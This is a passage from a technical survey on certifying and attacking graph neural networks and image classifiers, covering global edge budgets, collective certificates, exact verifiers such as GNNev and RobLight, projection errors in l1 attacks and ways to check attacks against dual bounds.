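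A global budget makes this problem much harder. Suppose the target t could gain a link to node a, and a could gain a link to node b, which strongly favours the wrong class. If the walk doesn't already reach a, the link from a to b does nothing by itself, and the link from t to a may do little. Together, they lead the walk to b. Under local budgets, the adversary can make the best changes at a whether or not the walk reaches it. Under a global budget, each change at a leaves one fewer for the other nodes, so the adversary has to compare combinations of changes. With features and a fixed linear bound, the gains from separate changes add up, which is why a second round of selection was enough.

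Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that the problem with a global budget is W[1]-hard. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve it in a running time that depends on the budget only through a multiplicative factor. They also rule out a fully polynomial approximation scheme. The proof uses a special case, the older problem of choosing the k new links to a web page that raise its PageRank the most.

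They therefore settle for a lower bound on the margin from a relaxed linear program. In effect, the relaxation counts some changed edges as less than one unit of the budget. The amount counted is how often the walk visits the edge's starting node, divided by an upper limit on how often it could do so in any allowed graph. If the walk rarely visits a node but could visit it often, changing an edge that starts there uses little of the budget, so the relaxed adversary can make more changes than the real one. Policy iteration computes the upper limits, with one run per node.

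Training doesn't need the dual because the worst graph for the current weights is available. The margin is linear in the class scores, so the learner can hold that graph fixed and differentiate through the scores. Training this way raised the share of certified nodes by around 13% at the attack strength used in training. On Citeseer, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed and false labels, rose from 0.70 to 0.72 with robust cross-entropy and to 0.73 with a hinge loss. A walk that returns to the target more often was also more robust, and accuracy fell by at most 0.5%.

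### One attack on many predictions

All the certificates so far apply to one node at a time. If an attacker could overturn any one of a thousand predictions with 12 changes, none of those predictions gets a certificate at Q = 12. But a single set of 12 changes can't overturn all thousand unless the changes lie close to all of those nodes. In *Collective Robustness Certificates*, Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) count how many predictions are guaranteed to survive a single attack on the whole graph.

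Their method starts from an ordinary certificate for each node n, which gives the smallest number of changes, p_n, that it can't rule out as harmful. Let c_m be the number of changes at node m, and let z_n be 1 if the prediction for node n might change. The adversary's problem is to

maximise Σ_n z_n subject to Σ c_m ≥ p_n z_n for every n, and Σ_m c_m ≤ Q,

where the first sum covers only the nodes that can influence node n. Each c_m is a non-negative whole number and each z_n is 0 or 1. Local budgets are simply upper limits on the c_m. For large graphs, Schuchardt and colleagues allow fractions, which makes the problem a linear program and can only overestimate the damage.

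Suppose 100 nodes have no neighbours in common and each has p_n = 3. With Q = 13, the separate certificates protect none of them. The linear program gives an upper bound of 13/3, or about 4.3, on the number of predictions that can change. The number must be whole, so at most four can change and at least 96 stay the same. The bound doesn't identify which 96, so a guarantee for a particular node still requires a certificate for that node.

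On Citeseer, the average certifiable radius for added words rose from 17 to 971 with Zügner and Günnemann's method as the starting point, and solving the linear program took 0.39 seconds on average. For deleted words, the average radius rose from 7 to 352 starting from randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and gives guarantees that hold with high probability.

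These averages make the improvement look larger than it is for most nodes. They weight each budget by the share of nodes that keep their guarantee at that budget, so a small share of nodes with guarantees at very large budgets raises the average a lot. In an experiment on Cora-ML that covered deleted words and deleted edges together, the largest number of deleted words at which at least half the nodes kept their guarantee rose from 6 to 39, which is a more informative measure of the improvement.

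The method can also impose limits that the original certificates ignore. In a test with 1,000 edge deletions, allowing at most one deletion per node more than doubled the share of certified nodes. The method can also limit how many nodes the adversary controls. But its advantage disappears when the adversary can add edges freely. In a two-layer network, the adversary could link any two nodes, so every node might influence every other, and all the changes count against every prediction.

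### Exact verification

Recent work has turned to exact answers for small networks. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, which accepts a range for each feature and both local and global budgets for edges. GNNev writes the network as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It first gives the solver only the last layer and the possible range of its inputs. If this relaxed problem contains no successful attack, the node is robust. Otherwise, GNNev adds the layer before it and runs the solver again.

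The budgets also narrow those ranges. Suppose a node adds up positive values from five neighbours and the adversary can remove at most two of the links. At least three values remain, so the sum can't fall below the total of the three smallest. Without the budget, the adversary could remove all five links, and the lower limit would be zero.

GNNev can handle changes to features and edges together, although the experiments test them separately. On a fraud-detection graph built from Amazon data, Liu and colleagues let the adversary change only the length of a username, between 1 and 10 characters. This very narrow box describes a realistic attack, because anyone can choose a new username. The attack changed the prediction for 29.1% of the nodes when the network averaged the values of each node's neighbours.

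*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) presents RobLight, which handles only changes to edges but is much faster than GNNev. RobLight first runs the exact network on one allowed graph to check whether the prediction changes, then computes quick interval bounds. If neither step settles the question, it picks an edge and repeats both steps with and without that edge. The two tools were compared on the Cora citation graph, using four-layer networks that sum the values of each node's neighbours and an adversary who can only delete edges. With a limit of 300 seconds per problem, RobLight solved 10,826 of 10,832 problems and GNNev solved 8,122. RobLight took an average of 0.22 seconds on the problems it solved, and GNNev took an average of 23 seconds on those it solved.

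Using the budget to tighten the bounds barely helped RobLight. The test allowed ten deletions, while the average node in these graphs has about two incoming links, so the budget would rarely have restricted the deletions at a single node. RobLight also tracks the budget as it splits on edges, so tighter bounds may add less.

RobLight can also find the exact number of deletions that each prediction withstands. Of the 2,708 nodes in Cora, 580 had predictions that a single deletion could change, and 1,447 had predictions that no set of deletions could change. RobLight ran out of time on 17 nodes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RobLight is faster than GNNev, but note that it can't produce the kind of certificate that mixed-integer programming solvers allow.

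Training requires a fast, differentiable estimate for many nodes at every step, so neither tool replaces the dual bound there. GNNev's running time grows quickly with the number of fragile edges, and RobLight's running time doubles with each additional fragile edge in the worst case.

All of these methods assume that the adversary acts after training. That assumption is often doubtful on a graph, because the attacker can alter the same graph that contains the labelled training nodes. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) gives the first useful certified guarantees for node predictions against changes to both the training labels and the edges.

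## Checking an attack or a bound

Any allowed perturbation gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and any multipliers that satisfy the dual constraints give an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, the perturbation and the multipliers are both optimal. A program that reports only the lower bound may understate the worst-case loss, and one that reports only the upper bound may overstate it.

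In the running example with B = 1, suppose an attacker spends the whole budget on feature 1, which has the largest weight, and then clips the result to the box. Feature 1 goes from 0.8 to −0.2 and is clipped back to 0, so 0.2 of the budget remains unused and the attack underestimates the worst-case loss. A defender who ignores the box overestimates that loss.

| Method | Moves | Drop in margin | Smallest margin |
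|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest feature, then clip | Feature 1 by 0.8 | 2.4 | −1.0 |
| Exact worst case | Feature 1 by 0.8, feature 2 by 0.2 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
| Ignore the box | Feature 1 by 1.0 | 3.0 | −1.6 |

All three methods show here that the prediction can change. But if the bias were 1.2 higher, the clipped attack would leave a margin of 0.2, so the prediction would look safe even though the true smallest margin would be −0.2. Ignoring the box causes a much less dangerous error. If the bias were 1.5 higher, the true smallest margin would be 0.1, but the bound without the box would be −0.1, so a safe prediction would get no certificate.

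### The checks in order

The first step in checking an attack is to confirm, from the perturbation itself rather than the loss that the program reports, that every altered feature is in its range and that the total change is within the budget. The next step is to run the model on the altered input and recompute the loss. Checking a bound involves confirming that λ + μ_j is at least |w_j| for every feature and recomputing the dual value from the multipliers.

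Next, check the signs of the multipliers. With λ = 2 and μ = (1, 0, −1, −1.5), every one of those inequalities holds, and the dual value is 2 + 0.8 − 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.3. This would leave a margin of 0.1 and certify a prediction that an attacker can change. The negative μ_3 and μ_4 make the result invalid. (Only the multiplier of an equality constraint may be negative.)

Complementary slackness shows where a remaining difference comes from. For any feasible attack t and feasible multipliers,

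dual value − drop = λ(B − Σ t_j) + Σ μ_j(r_j − t_j) + Σ (λ + μ_j − |w_j|) t_j.

No term on the right can be negative. For the clipped attack and the best multipliers, λ = 2 and μ_1 = 1, the only non-zero term is λ times the unused budget, 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. For the exact attack and the bound that ignores the box, the only non-zero term is (3 − 2) × 0.2 = 0.2, because the attack uses 0.2 of the budget on feature 2, where each unit raises the loss by 2, less than λ = 3.

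The next check is to try two limiting cases. With a very large budget, the drop should be Σ r_j |w_j| = 4.9. With a very wide box, it should be B times the largest weight. At B = 10 in the original box, the drop should be 4.9, but the clipped attack still gives 2.4 and the formula without the box gives 30. A small budget such as 0.5 would not reveal either mistake.

For a linear score, the largest drop must also be concave in the budget. The correct drops at budgets of 0.5 and 1.5 are 1.5 and 3.8, so the drop at a budget of 1 must be at least their average, 2.65, and the clipped attack's 2.4 is too low. Averaging the best perturbations for budgets of 0.5 and 1.5 gives a better attack, which moves feature 1 by 0.65 and feature 2 by 0.35, uses the full budget of 1, and lowers the margin by 2.65. Concavity alone doesn't show that the drops are correct, because the clipped attack's own drops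 are concave in the budget, and so are those of the formula without the box.

Finally, enumerating a small instance provides a separate check. If each feature in the running example takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there are 14,641 possible inputs. Among those within a total distance of 1 from the original, the lowest score is −1.4. This check uses only the classifier and the constraints, so it doesn't repeat any mistake in the derivation. The grid contains the exact answer only because the reaches and the budget are multiples of 0.1. In general, a grid gives another lower bound on the loss.

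Enumeration also helps catch misprints. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein's printed formula for the steepest step orders the coordinates from the smallest gradient to the largest, but their proof uses the opposite order. Following the printed formula would lower the margin in the running example by only 0.8.

### Why clipping afterwards is not a projection

Croce and Hein found the clipping mistake in earlier attacks, which projected onto the budget alone and then clipped to the box. Projecting means replacing a proposed point with the nearest allowed point in Euclidean distance.

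Let v_j be the size of the proposed change to feature j, and r_j the largest change the box allows in that direction. Projecting onto the budget alone subtracts the same amount τ from every v_j and sets negative results to zero, with τ chosen so that the changes add up to B. In the running example, a gradient step of size 1 gives v = (3, 2, 1, 0.5). With τ = 2, the projection is (1, 0, 0, 0). Clipping each change to r_j then gives (0.8, 0, 0, 0), the attack that lowers the margin by 2.4.

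The trouble is that τ is too large. It makes the changes fit the budget before clipping, and clipping then frees some budget that no other feature gets to use. The exact projection chooses τ with the box already in place:

t_j = min( max(v_j − τ, 0), r_j ), with Σ t_j = B.

If clipping the proposal to the box already satisfies the budget, τ is zero. In this example, τ = 1.8 gives (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0), the exact worst case.

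More steps don't necessarily correct the error. From (0.8, 0, 0, 0), another step of size 1 followed by the same projection and clipping leads back to the same point. With a step size of 0.1, starting from the clean input, the attack reaches the exact worst case at the sixth step but then moves away and settles at changes of 0.8 and 0.1, for a drop of 2.6. An attack that returns its last point instead of its best one would underestimate the worst-case loss.

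Croce and Hein prove that the exact projection always uses at least as much of the budget as projecting and clipping, and strictly more under weak conditions. In their simulations, projecting and clipping often gave points far inside the budget when a step changed fewer than about 50 coordinates. They find τ exactly by sorting the 2n values at which some coordinate starts to move or reaches its limit. After their paper was accepted, they learned that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had already derived the form of the solution in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, using bisection to find τ. Wang and colleagues' paper misprints the sign function as 0 instead of −1 for negative numbers, so a literal implementation could never lower a feature.

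### What the box changed in the attack

At a budget of 12, the steepest step inside the box changes only about 25 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 coordinates on average, if pixel values are uniformly distributed. An attack with only 100 such sparse steps would make slow progress. Croce and Hein's attack, ℓ1-APGD, therefore starts by changing 20% of the coordinates per step. At regular checkpoints, it resets this number to two thirds of the number of coordinates changed in its best perturbation so far. It also adjusts the step size automatically. The stronger version uses three times the budget for the first 30% of the steps and twice the budget for the next 30%, which gives it a good starting point for searching within the true budget.

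The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of 1,000 test images that a network classifies correctly both before and after the attack. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. SLIDE is an earlier gradient attack that changes a fixed 1% of the coordinates at each step. AutoAttack here combines ℓ1-APGD run with two losses, a separate attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients.

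| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | SLIDE, 100 steps | ℓ1-APGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with ℓ1-APGD | 87.1% | 66.6% | 61.3% | 60.3% |
| Trained against three norms | 82.1% | 53.2% | 49.7% | 46.5% |
| Trained against Euclidean changes | 89.1% | 32.3% | 27.1% | 24.0% |
| Contrastive pretraining | 83.8% | 18.2% | 10.9% | 7.6% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 79.4% | 33.3% | 41.4% | 16.9% |

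The original paper on the network with contrastive pretraining reported a robust accuracy of 59.63%, almost eight times AutoAttack's figure. The last row shows why the ensemble includes a random search. Square Attack alone cut that network's accuracy to 20.2%, about half its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD.

These figures combine the effects of the exact projection, the choice of coordinates and the step sizes. To isolate the projection, Croce and Hein ran each gradient attack with both versions of the projection on two networks. The exact projection improved the attacks in almost all cases, though only slightly for the older ones, so handling the box exactly accounts for only part of the differences in the table.

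A weak attack does more harm in training than in testing. When Croce and Hein trained a network against ten steps of SLIDE, it stayed robust to SLIDE, but its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD fell to nearly zero partway through training. Training with ten steps of ℓ1-APGD avoided this. That network had 59.7% accuracy against five other attacks combined, slightly below its 60.3% under AutoAttack, which suggests mild overfitting to the attack used in training.

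### Other budgets

When the budget limits the largest change, the budget and the box each restrict every coordinate to an interval. Clipping to one interval and then the other, in either order, gives the nearest point in their intersection. Liang and colleagues prove this and show that the same shortcut fails for Euclidean budgets, where either order always gives an allowed point but generally not the nearest one.

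In the earlier example with a Euclidean budget of 1.2, scaling the changes to the budget and then clipping lowered the margin by 4.07, while the exact solution lowered it by 4.42. Clipping the proposal of (3, 2, 1, 0.5) first and then scaling it lowers the margin by 4.06. Wang and colleagues derive the exact projection for this budget too. AutoAttack's version for Euclidean budgets clips first, and Liang and colleagues found that order a much better approximation in practice. The example takes a far larger step than a real attack would, so the near tie between the two orders is weak evidence about typical use.

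The same problem arises in attacks that look for the smallest successful change. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and finds the nearest point on it inside the box. DeepFool, an older attack, ignores the box when finding the nearest point, then clips the result to fit. If the clean margin in the running example were 2.6, DeepFool would lower feature 1 by 0.87, clip the change to 0.8 and stop short of the boundary. The exact solution would lower feature 1 by 0.8 and raise feature 2 by 0.1.

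Clipping a finished attack is even worse. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* adds a cap of 16/255 on each coordinate to a budget of 4 on CIFAR-10. ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 92.2% of images when it enforced the cap at every step, but on only 46.7% when it applied the cap only at the end. For FMN, an attack that minimises the size of the change, the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%. The lower rates would make the network look far more robust than it is.

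### When the attack and the bound disagree

If the loss from an attack exceeds the upper bound by more than rounding error, either the perturbation breaks a constraint, the multipliers are invalid, or the two programs solve different problems, perhaps because only one rescales the inputs.

An attack that falls short of the bound is harder to interpret, because the attack may be weak, the bound loose, or both. The earlier network with two hidden units, whose true smallest margin is 0.8, has both problems. The relaxed bound is 0.18, while a gradient attack that starts at the clean input gets stuck there, at a margin of 1.8. Improving the attack and the bound separately shows how much each contributes to the gap. The attack reaches 0.8 if it starts with feature 1 lowered by 0.2, and splitting the first unit raises the bound to 0.8.

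For larger networks, one can try to strengthen the attack with more random starts, more steps, a different loss and a search without gradients. Tuning the slopes of the ReLU relaxations or splitting more units should tighten the bound. If either result improves, it was not optimal before, but a lack of improvement in both proves nothing. The input that minimises the linear lower bound can also be tried as an attack by running the exact network on it, as in the test for non-robust graph nodes. When several examples share a budget, a gap can remain even if the attack and the bound are both optimal, as in the two-point example, where the total losses are 3.1 and 3.25.

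One sign of a weak attack, which can be checked without a bound, is that its success rate falls when the adversary gets more freedom. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* reports that ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images for an ImageNet vision transformer without a cap, and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the true uncapped success rate is at least 78.75%. In a similar case on another network, running the attack five times instead of once reduced the difference between the two settings from 4 points to 2.

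The choice of loss can matter even more. Liang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with a general constrained solver and a budget of 12 on the sum of changes. With the same network and allowed set, robust accuracy was 17.93% when the solver maximised the cross-entropy and 0.01% when it used the margin.

Their solver also reports how far its answer violates the constraints and how close it is to a stationary point, where no small allowed move improves the loss to first order. This is useful because AutoAttack's usual step limits often stopped the search while it was still improving. But a stationary point needn't be the worst case. For example, the clean input is a stationary point in the two-unit network.

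### Recent evidence on sparse budgets

Most networks have no tight bound to compare with, so researchers rely on attacks. Attacks give only upper bounds on robust accuracy, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) point out.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows how large the error can be when the budget limits the number of changed pixels. The standard test for this budget is sparse-AutoAttack, which combines two versions of a gradient method, sPGD, with a random search, Sparse-RS. The paper's new attack, GRS, uses the gradient to choose which pixels to swap and what values to give them, but keeps a change only if it makes the true loss worse for the model. The table gives robust accuracy with 20 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet.

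| Network | Better sPGD run | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against sPGD (sAT) | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sPGD (sTRADES) | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Euclidean changes | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, XCiT transformer | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 23.4% |

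In the last column, an image counts as robust only if both sparse-AutoAttack and GRS fail on it. For two of these networks, the standard ensemble overstated robust accuracy by at least five percentage points.

Gradient methods work poorly here because changing a whole pixel is a large step, and the error in the gradient's prediction grows with the curvature of the margin. On the two networks trained against sPGD, the gradient's ranking of candidate pixels was negatively correlated with their true effects. Making GRS accept every proposed change, as sPGD does, raised the share of unbroken images by 9 to 29 percentage points.

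In 17 of 18 main settings, GRS matched or beat the best single member of the ensemble, and either beat the whole ensemble or came within one point of it. GRS needs 3 units of computation per image, while the ensemble needs up to 7. But GRS was significantly weaker than the ensemble on the network trained against Euclidean changes, so running both gives a safer estimate.

Repeating an experiment with new random seeds does not reveal this kind of error. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports average robust accuracies of 61.2% to 65.5% for four training methods under sparse-AutoAttack with 20 changed pixels. The spread over three runs was only 0.2 to 0.7 points. But adding GRS to the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble lowered the estimated robust accuracy of the sTRADES network by 5 points without retraining.
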